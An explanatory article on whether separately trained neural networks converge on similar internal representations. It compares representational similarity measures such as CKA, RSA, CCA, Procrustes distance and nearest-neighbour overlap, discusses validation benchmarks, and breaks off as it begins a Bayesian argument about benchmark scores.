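# Testing whether neural networks' representations converge, and what benchmark performance can show

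## What does it mean to say that neural networks' representations converge?

A neural network is a computer program built from simple connected units, arranged in layers, that learns patterns from data by adjusting the connections between units. Companies and universities train many of these networks separately, on different data and for different tasks. Representational convergence is the idea that, as such networks grow larger or more capable, they arrange the same inputs internally in increasingly similar ways. Researchers have discussed versions of this idea for about a decade, and the best-known version comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Its claim is still disputed. Some of the dispute is about data, but much of it arises because "converge" covers several claims that need different evidence.

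### Layers, vectors and distances

Suppose someone has three captioned photographs, of a dog, a cat and a jellyfish. They feed the photographs into a vision model and the captions into a large language model, a network that has learned from large amounts of text. Images and text are different *modalities*, the term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses for the kinds of data a model can take in or produce.

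Each photograph enters the vision model as a grid of numbers. The first layer turns the grid into a list of numbers, the second layer turns that list into another, and so on up to the output, which might be the label "dog". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer. The list of numbers a layer produces is the network's *representation* of the photograph at that layer. The list is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units (often thousands). The language model produces a vector for each caption in much the same way.

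Within one network, similar inputs tend to have vectors that are close together. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), a language model's vector for "dog" is fairly near those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". These distances arise largely during *pre-training*, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training. In this stage, a model learns patterns from a large body of data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text or a hidden patch of an image.

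Developers then use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring, to measure what a network can do. The vision model's score might be the share of ten thousand photographs that it labels correctly. That score depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same score could still represent the dog, the cat and the jellyfish in quite different arrangements.

### Why compare relations and not coordinates

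A vision model with a layer of only two units might place the dog at (1, 0), the cat at (0.8, 0.6) and the jellyfish at (0, −1). Another vision model might place them at (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The second layout is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between the animals are the same. In both, the dog and cat are 0.63 apart, the dog and jellyfish 1.41, and the cat and jellyfish 1.79. The distances match even though each animal's coordinates differ between the models, and the first model's dog has the same coordinates as the second's jellyfish.

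Training a neural network starts from random connection strengths, so nothing ties a particular unit or direction to a particular meaning. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network several times on images of handwritten digits. Each run produced a different layout, but the distances between the images were approximately the same. They also compared two published sets of English word vectors, built from different data, on about 20,000 words. The two vectors for a given word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular). When they instead described each word by its similarity to the same 300 randomly chosen anchor words in both sets, the average rose to 0.86, even though the underlying vectors had not changed. The lists of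 each word's ten nearest neighbours still overlapped only partly, with scores of 0.34 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, so how similar the two sets appear depends on the measure used.

Comparing two networks' representations number by number is also difficult because their layers may differ in size, and one cannot subtract a vector of 768 numbers from a vector of 4,096. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that plugging one network's layers directly into another fails even when the networks differ only in that order. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brains, or a brain with a computer model. *Representational geometry* recommends tabulating how dissimilar each pair of stimuli is within each system and then comparing the tables,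 which removes the need to match units one to one.

This also makes images and text comparable. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with fruit on their project page. If a text model and an image model match, the vectors for the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar to each other as the vectors for pictures of the two fruits. The only other thing needed is a list of which caption belongs to which picture. *Representational similarity* is the degree to which two networks place the same inputs in similar relations to one another. Some measures of it use the whole table of relations and others use only each input's nearest neighbours, and the choice matters a lot.

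### From Anna Karenina to Plato

Bansal and colleagues described two extreme outcomes that training could have. In the "snowflakes" scenario, successful networks with different starting points, architectures or objectives have incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks end up with roughly the same representations despite these differences. Two predictions follow from the Anna Karenina scenario. The internal parts of successful networks should be interchangeable ("all roads lead to Rome"). A network that is larger, or trained longer or on more data, should also learn a better version of the same representation, so swapping in its early layers should improve a weaker network ("more is better"). Bansal and colleagues call both scenarios cartoons, and real networks can fall anywhere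 in between.

The Anna Karenina scenario leaves open what the common representation represents. Huh and colleagues propose an answer in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks differ in training objective, data and modality. On this view, the photograph of the dog and its caption are both projections of the same world, like the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave, and a network that models either kind of data well enough recovers the statistics of the events behind both.

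They also work out one concrete candidate for the endpoint. Take a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events, and a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur near each other in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best representation for this job is one where the inner product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations:

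$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If a and b each have probability 0.1, they would occur together with probability 0.01 by chance. If they actually occur together with probability 0.02, that is twice as often, and the PMI is log 2. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share a picture or a caption. Pictures then co-occur exactly as often as their captions do, so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from captions arrive at the same table of PMI values, although neither was trained on any of the other's data.

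That argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption, which ordinary data violate. One caption fits many photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample that Huh and colleagues give themselves. For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which similarity can rise only to a limit set by how much information the two kinds of input share and by each model's capacity.

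### Three claims inside the hypothesis

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, count five separate theses here and complain that Huh and colleagues defend all of them "without really distinguishing them". For the purpose of testing, three claims are enough:

- *Similarity*: two separately trained networks arrange the same inputs alike, more than chance would produce.
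- *Trend*: that similarity rises as some stated variable increases, such as size or benchmark performance. This is convergence proper.
- *World model*: the arrangement that the networks approach reflects the statistics of the world that generated the data.

Testing the similarity claim requires measuring one pair of networks and estimating what an unrelated pair would score. That result can't establish a trend, since smaller networks might have matched just as well. Testing the trend claim requires many networks in order and a score that is comparable across them. Such a score is hard to get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that extra width or depth alone can raise a raw similarity score. A trend also doesn't imply a close match. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, similarity rose with language-modelling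 performance but reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a major difference still to be explained.

More measurements of the same kind will not settle the world-model claim. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading, in which networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a strong one, in which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that matching tables of relations cannot show what the tables represent. Two networks might match because they share a quirk of design or data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives roughly that explanation for language models. It reports that networks with random, untrained connections were more similar to each other than trained ones were, and attributes the similarity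 left after training to shared architecture and data statistics.

Ramidi and Scharp give another argument against the strong reading. The vectors for "dragon" in English and in Portuguese occupy almost the same position relative to the words for serpent and monster, even though there are no dragons for either vector to track. This is a weaker objection to the modest reading, because people's habit of writing about dragons is part of what generates text.

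Evidence for the world-model claim would have to compare networks' representations with something outside the networks. Huh and colleagues find that distances between colours, whether computed from co-occurrence in images or taken from language models, resemble the distances people perceive. This is the right kind of test, but it uses human perception as the standard. The result therefore fits about as well with Ramidi and Scharp's explanation that text and images share structure because people who experience the world in similar ways made both.

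Later work has mostly narrowed the claims about similarity and trend. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near which. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, accept that image and text models share broad categories but find no evidence of a single shared representation. For example, with enough pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption names the same model of car in any pose. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, write that convergence "remains underspecified" until one says what converges. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the hypothesis, in its idealised form, means that networks agree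 on all distances between inputs, while the main evidence for it is that their nearest neighbours overlap, which is a far weaker criterion.

### Convergence across what?

Anyone claiming convergence should also say how the networks differ. The smallest difference is the random seed, which sets the initial connection strengths and the order of the training data. Moschella and colleagues' repeated training runs differ in this way. A match across seeds shows that a training recipe gives repeatable results, but the networks share everything else, and any of it could have caused the match.

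Networks can also differ in architecture (the kind and arrangement of layers) or in training objective. For example, Bansal and colleagues compared image networks trained with human labels to networks of the same architecture trained without them. But stronger networks trained on the same data may match because they are better at picking up that dataset's peculiarities. Quanta Magazine therefore ranks convergence across datasets as more compelling evidence, and convergence across modalities as stronger still.

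Even a vision model and a language model are not fully independent, because whoever wrote a picture's caption had usually looked at the picture. Alexei Efros, one of the sceptics behind *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that the images and text in the Wikipedia dataset used for the 2024 experiment contain very similar information by design. Some vision models, such as CLIP, also learned from captioned images, so a match between them and a language model is weak evidence of convergence across modalities.

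A claim of convergence can also be about two particular networks or about two training recipes. Shi and colleagues define convergence between recipes as the probability that two networks, one newly trained with each recipe, would meet a given criterion of similarity. Comparing two downloaded models shows only whether those two models are similar.

### Three ways benchmark performance enters the argument

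Researchers sometimes treat performance as direct evidence of shared representations. Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations, and they take the usefulness of the same pre-trained networks across many tasks as one sign of convergence. This reasoning infers representational similarity from *functional similarity* (the same outputs for the same inputs). Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. They consider only the opposite inference safe, that if outputs differ, representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. Equal scores are even weaker evidence than similar outputs, because two vision models that each label 90% of photographs correctly might make mistakes on entirely different photographs, in which case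 both would be right on only 80%.

Performance can also mean the score of a *stitched* network. A researcher feeds the output of network A's early layers through a small trainable connecting layer into the later layers of network B, then runs the combination on a benchmark. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the result tests the networks' internal representations. Bansal and colleagues call the rise in error, relative to B alone, the stitching penalty. A low penalty means that B's later layers can use A's representation, at least for that task and with that kind of connecting layer.

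Finally, researchers can plot similarity against performance. Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their average score on VTAB, a collection of visual tasks, and measured how similar the models within each group were. For language models, they used a measure of how well each one predicts text. Here the benchmark only puts the networks in order, and a separate measurement compares their representations. The trend claim needs such a variable, but better-scoring networks also tend to be larger and to have had more training data, so a rising line doesn't show whether similarity follows performance, size or training data. Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to a vision model scored higher on common-sense and mathematics benchmarks. One would expect this if the networks were approaching an accurate model of the world, but also if similarity and scores both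 simply rose with size.

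## How can the similarity of two representation spaces be measured?

The standard measures all turn two tables, X and Y, into a single number. To make the tables, a researcher picks n inputs and one layer from each network, runs the inputs through both networks, and records each input's vector as a row. Row 1 might hold the vector for a dog photograph in X and the vector for its caption in Y. Each column is one unit of the layer, so X and Y usually have different numbers of columns.

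Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, put the number of published methods at over 100. The methods differ mainly in their *invariances*, the changes to a representation that leave the score exactly as it was. Four kinds of change matter most here:

- *Rotation* (or reflection), which keeps every distance and angle.
- *Uniform scaling*, which multiplies every distance by the same factor.
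- *Invertible linear maps*, which may also stretch some directions and squeeze others, so long as they flatten none of them completely.
- *Order-preserving changes of distance*, such as squaring every distance. The numbers change, but whichever of two pairs was closer stays closer.

A similarity measure needs some invariance, since two training runs of the same network can produce representations that differ by a rotation. But a measure can't distinguish representations that differ only by a change it is invariant to, so choosing a measure means deciding in advance which differences to ignore.

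### Comparing tables of distances

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. One computes the distance δ between every pair of rows of X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(\{\delta(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\delta(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

With 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 entries. The correlation ρ is usually Spearman's, which replaces each distance with its rank in the list, so the score stays the same if the distances change but their order doesn't. Pearson's correlation uses the distances themselves, so such a change can alter the score.

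RSA gives every pair the same weight, and almost all pairs are far apart. If each of the 1,000 inputs has ten nearest neighbours, pairs of neighbours make up at most 2% of the list. Two networks can therefore disagree about most neighbours and still get a high score.

The choice of δ also matters because RSA's invariances depend on it, as the survey by Klabunde and colleagues notes. Wu and colleagues describe RSA as invariant to rotation. This is right for Euclidean distance and for cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors), but wrong for the distance that RSA's inventors used, one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors' entries. For example, the entries of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of −1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0), whose entries have a correlation of +1.

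### Looking for shared directions

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is based on weighted sums of units. One searches for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. One then searches for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower table has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the r correlations:

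$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

Because the weights can be chosen freely, applying an invertible linear map to X or Y does not change the result. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports the argument for this invariance, which is that a following linear layer could undo any such map and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The argument against it is that such maps affect training.

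CCA between two representations can be 1 even when every input has a different nearest neighbour in each. For example, if four inputs lie at the corners of a rectangle 1 wide and 3 high, each corner's nearest neighbour is the one beside it. If the rectangle is stretched to ten times its width, each corner's nearest neighbour becomes the one above or below it, but CCA between the original and stretched layouts is still exactly 1.

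CCA also fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 768 units and 500 photographs, weighted sums of the units can reproduce any pattern of values across the photographs, so in general any two such representations get a perfect score.

*Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) deals with part of this problem. It first finds each table's *principal components*, the perpendicular directions in which its vectors vary, ordered from most to least variation. It keeps enough of them to account for, typically, 99% of the variance, discards the rest as noise, and then runs CCA. Stretching a direction can change which components are kept, so SVCCA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling but not to every invertible linear map. It still treats the kept components equally, however much variance each accounts for. *Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) runs CCA without discarding any components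 and gives more weight to correlations along directions that account for more of the original representation.

### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is probably the most widely used measure for neural networks. In its linear form, one subtracts each column's mean and computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

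where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes out if one makes an n-by-n table of inner products between inputs for each network, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and normalises. So linear CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

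*Kernel* CKA replaces the inner product with another similarity function, most often exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If σ is small, only near neighbours count as similar, and CKA becomes a local measure. With a fixed σ, CKA also loses its invariance to scaling, so researchers normally set σ relative to the distances in the data. An *unbiased* version of CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects for the inflation of scores in small samples.

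*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) makes the relation to CCA explicit. Let M_ia be the squared overlap between X's i-th principal direction and Y's a-th, each taken as a pattern over the n inputs. A CCA score adds up the M_ia with equal weights. Linear CKA weights each one by the variances λ_i and μ_a along the two directions:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,M_{ia}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_a\mu_a^2}}$$

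This weighting makes CKA depend heavily on the few largest components. Suppose one network's representation has four perpendicular directions with standard deviations of 10, 3, 3 and 3, and a second network's representation keeps only the first. The second network has lost all the information in the other three directions, which hold a fifth of the variance, but linear CKA between the two is still 0.99.

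### Rotating one space onto the other

*Orthogonal Procrustes* distance is what remains after one rotates or reflects X to fit Y as closely as possible:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, so there is no need to search over rotations. If the layers differ in width, researchers pad the narrower one with zeros. Before computing the distance, they usually centre both tables and scale them to the same total size, which adds invariance to scaling and puts d² between 0 (a perfect fit) and 2. In the example with spreads of 10, 3, 3 and 3, d² is 0.23, which shows the difference more clearly than CKA's 0.99. Procrustes distance ignores only orientation and overall size, so two networks score well only if their actual distances match.

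### Comparing neighbours only

*Neighbour overlap* is the measure behind the main results of Huh and colleagues, who call it the mutual k-nearest-neighbour metric. For each input i, one lists the k nearest other inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and counts how many appear in both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The score depends only on which inputs are among each input's k nearest neighbours. The order of those neighbours, their exact distances and the arrangement of inputs beyond the k-th neighbour have no effect. The score therefore stays the same under any change that preserves the order of distances from each input. Unrelated representations would share about k/(n − 1) of their neighbours by chance, where n is the number of inputs.

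Some studies use a variant, *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs on the two lists together. If 5 of 10 neighbours match, overlap is 0.5 but Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33, so one shouldn't compare scores across the two. (Huh and colleagues' own summary table describes their metric as the Jaccard version, although their formula divides by k.)

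They also define a hybrid, *centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment* (CKNNA). It is CKA computed only over pairs that are neighbours in both networks:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

Here K̄ and L̄ are the two networks' centred tables of inner products. The switch α_ij is 1 if j is among i's k nearest neighbours in both tables, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include every other item, CKNNA becomes CKA. Setting all the retained products to 1 turns the sum A(K, L) into a count of shared neighbours, which is neighbour overlap. CKNNA therefore measures how similar two shared neighbours are, but not how the networks arrange anything else. Gröger and colleagues apply the switch before centring instead of after it, which can change the score.

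| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Order-preserving change of distances | What has little or no effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | invariant | invariant | no | invariant | the sizes of distances |
| CCA | invariant | invariant | invariant | no | how much variance each direction carries |
| SVCCA | invariant | invariant | no | no | low-variance directions |
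| Linear CKA | invariant | invariant | no | no | all but the largest components |
| Kernel CKA | invariant | if σ scales too | no | no | with small σ, how distant inputs are arranged |
| Procrustes | invariant | after normalising | no | no | orientation only |
| Neighbour overlap | invariant | invariant | no | invariant | distances, and everything past the k-th neighbour |
| CKNNA | invariant | invariant | no | no | pairs that are not neighbours in both networks |

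### Two examples on a line

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as two toy cases show. In both, each network's representation has a single unit, so each input is a point on a line. Linear CKA is then the squared correlation between the inputs' positions in the two networks.

Linear CKA can be close to 1 even when no input keeps its nearest neighbour. In this example, eight inputs lie on a line in two clusters of four, labelled a, b, c and d within each cluster. Network A puts them at 0, 1, 5 and 6 in the first cluster and at 100, 101, 105 and 106 in the second. Network B uses the same positions but swaps b and c in each cluster. The nearest-neighbour pairs are a–b and c–d in A, but a–c and b–d in B, so overlap at k = 1 is 0. Both networks have a mean position of 53 and a sum of squared deviations of 20,052, and the sum of cross-products is 20,020. The correlation is therefore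 0.998, and linear CKA is 0.997.

Two networks can give inputs the same nearest neighbours but arrange them differently overall. Suppose six inputs form three pairs, and the members of each pair are 1 apart. The pairs start at 0, 10 and 100 in network A, and at 0, 100 and 10 in network B. Every input's nearest neighbour is its partner in both networks, so nearest-neighbour overlap is 1. But because the second and third pairs have swapped places, the correlation between the inputs' positions in A and B is −0.335, and linear CKA is 0.11.

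| Measure | Same clusters, different neighbours | Same neighbours, different layout |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.997 | 0.11 |
| CCA | 0.998 | 0.335 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Procrustes d² (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) | 0.003 | 1.33 |
| Kernel CKA, σ = 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Unbiased kernel CKA, σ = 1 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

As the last two rows show, CKA with a narrow kernel ranks the two cases in the opposite order from CKA with inner products, so a CKA score should be reported with its kernel. The 0.65 is also misleading because it comes entirely from each input's similarity to itself. When the unbiased version removes that contribution, the score falls below zero.

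Both answers are correct. In the first case, the networks agree only on the two broad categories. In the second, they agree on which inputs are near-duplicates but not on how the groups relate. The claim that networks approach the same distances between all inputs needs a high score on linear CKA, RSA or Procrustes. Overlap is the right test if the claim is only that they share neighbours.

Real representations are rarely this extreme, and the measures agree more on them. When Huh and colleagues applied several measures to their 78 vision models, most ranked the models' similarities in much the same way. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between CKA and RSA scores across brain regions in scans of people looking at scenes, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to a high-level visual area and lower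 ones to early visual areas. The measures agree less on comparisons between vision and language models, where agreement matters most for testing convergence. Huh and colleagues' results for these comparisons depended on the measure and on what the vision models had learned to do.

### How flexible should the comparison be?

One might hope to avoid the choice by asking only whether two representations contain the same information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show why this doesn't work without a further decision. Their framework starts from *usable information*, which is how much a representation Z helps a predictor from some fixed family V to predict a target T:

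$$I_{V}(Z\to T)=H_{V}(T\mid\varnothing)-H_{V}(T\mid Z)$$

The first term is the lowest loss a predictor in V can reach without Z as input, and the second is the lowest loss with it. If V contains only linear predictors, information that Z encodes nonlinearly doesn't count.

In their experiments, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all behave as estimates of usable information, each under its own restriction on V. Similarity therefore depends on which maps one allows. The rectangle and its stretched copy count as different if only rotations are allowed, but as identical if any linear map is.

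If any map between two representation spaces is allowed, calling them similar means very little. Any two networks that preserve all the details of their inputs would then count as identical, however they arrange those details, because some map converts each network's representation into the other's. Convergence is therefore an interesting claim only if it specifies a restricted set of maps.

### Preparation also changes the score

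The tables X and Y depend on researchers' choices. A language model produces a vector for every *token* (a word or part of a word), so researchers need a rule for getting a single vector per caption. Huh and colleagues averaged over the tokens. When they used the last token's vector instead, they found no strong similarity to vision models. They also cut off extreme values, scaled every vector to length 1, compared many pairs of layers and reported the highest score. These choices are defensible, but someone who made different ones could report a different score for the same models using the same measure.

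### Checking measures against differences in behaviour

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. They then switched to neighbour overlap, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the CKA results. With over 100 measures available, a determined researcher could probably find one that shows a trend, so it would help to have independent grounds for deciding which measures to trust.

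Researchers have tested similarity measures in two ways. In *grounding by prediction*, they treat differences in the networks' outputs as the ground truth and check whether a measure tracks them. In *grounding by design*, they use networks built to differ in a known way and check whether a measure can tell the groups apart.

The first kind is modelled on *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021). They wanted a measure that is sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and stable under changes that don't. They began with two simple tests on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018.

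The stability test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in random seed. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. It is hard to believe that changing the seed alters a representation more than several layers of processing do. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and layer 4 or 10 of a single model.

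For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They recorded when each measure's distance between the reduced and intact layers exceeded its distance between two seeds. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the representation, to label film reviews as positive or negative. With the intact layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

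| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds that between seeds | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the damage only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA was slow to detect it because it weights by variance, as described above.

The main study contained 30,480 comparisons. In each set of representations, Ding and colleagues took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. They then computed the rank correlation between every other representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy (1 would mean that distance tracks the shortfall perfectly). These are the results for language models:

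| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | sentences that defeat a common shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
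| Seeds of both training stages | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes has the best average, 0.58, though it comes first in only one row. The last two rows are probably more important for convergence, because they involve separately trained networks with real differences in ability. No measure tracked those differences well. In a similar test with image networks and corrupted photographs, the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

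Equally accurate networks can have different representations, so a measure may score lower on this kind of test because it detects a real difference.

### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran the broadest comparison so far, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It has two tests grounded by prediction and four by design:

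- *Accuracy difference*: do representations differ more when accuracies do?
- *Output difference*: do they differ more when predictions on individual inputs do?
- *Random labels*: can the measure separate networks that learned true labels from networks that memorised partly or wholly random ones?
- *Shortcuts*: can it separate networks by how far they could rely on an artificial clue to the answer, planted in the training data?
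- *Augmentation*: can it separate networks by how much their training data had been distorted to make them robust?
- *Layer order*: within one network, does similarity fall as layers get farther apart?

In the random-label, shortcut and augmentation tests, each group usually had five networks trained with different seeds, and the measure should give higher scores to pairs of networks from the same group than to pairs from different groups. The table shows one example from language (BERT on film reviews), then one from vision (ResNet18, a small image network, on 100 categories of photographs). The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and the score from random guessing depends on how many pairs belong to the same group.

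| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | SVCCA | Neighbours (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.08 / 0.29 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
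| Augmentation | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best for language, vision and graphs alike. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for vision, and neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

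Preparing the representations differently also changed the results in ReSi, which includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the representations to a common size. On the random-label test for BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86. Overall size evidently carried information about how the network had been trained, and scaling removed it.

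ReSi supports using neighbour-based measures on images, but it doesn't validate them for comparing images with text. Its tests compare networks of the same modality, usually of the same architecture, and only at the last layer. Its largest language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, is very small by 2026 standards. It is an open question whether a measure that can tell one group of five ResNets from another also gives meaningful scores when comparing a vision model with a language model.

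### Telling families of networks apart

More recent validation studies have compared a wider range of architectures. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu and colleagues tested similarity measures on 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used human labels. All the models learned from the same photographs, so the training data could not explain differences between them. The researchers judged a measure to be good if it scored pairs of models from the same family higher than pairs from different families. They quantified this separation with d′, the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

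A longer study by the same group added further measures. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, report these values:

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual units) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction of one representation from the other | 2.09 |
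| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

RSA and linear CKA score almost the same because they are mathematically equivalent under suitable centring. Among the measures that fit a map from one network to the other, separation gets worse as the maps get more flexible. This is expected from Almudévar and Ortega's account, since a more flexible map can remove more of the differences. Neighbour overlap wasn't tested.

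Wu and colleagues also combined all seven measures using a method from genetics that reinforces similarities on which several measures agree. The combination reached a d′ of 12.42, while simply averaging the measures brought no such gain. The individual measures therefore seem to capture different information about the networks. The same approach also worked for matching visual regions across the brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 images.

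This criterion is awkward for testing convergence, though, because it assumes that networks from different families should look different. If capable networks converge whatever their architecture, a measure that correctly detected this would get a low d′. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that convergence across families may sometimes occur, and their own combined measure gives a possible example. It grouped networks trained without labels together across architectures, so that a convolutional network trained without labels was closer to a transformer trained without labels than to a convolutional network trained with labels.

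SVCCA and PWCCA may therefore score low either because they are poor at detecting differences between families, or because the information that a linear map can extract really is much the same in every family. Wu and colleagues leave this open, and d′ alone can't show which explanation is right.

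## Does equal success on a benchmark show that two networks share representations?

Suppose two separately trained vision models each label 90% of a benchmark's photographs correctly. How far this supports the claim that they represent photographs alike depends on how often networks with dissimilar representations do just as well. Let S mean that the two networks' representations are similar, by some stated measure and threshold, and let E mean that both networks reach 90%. Bayes' rule gives

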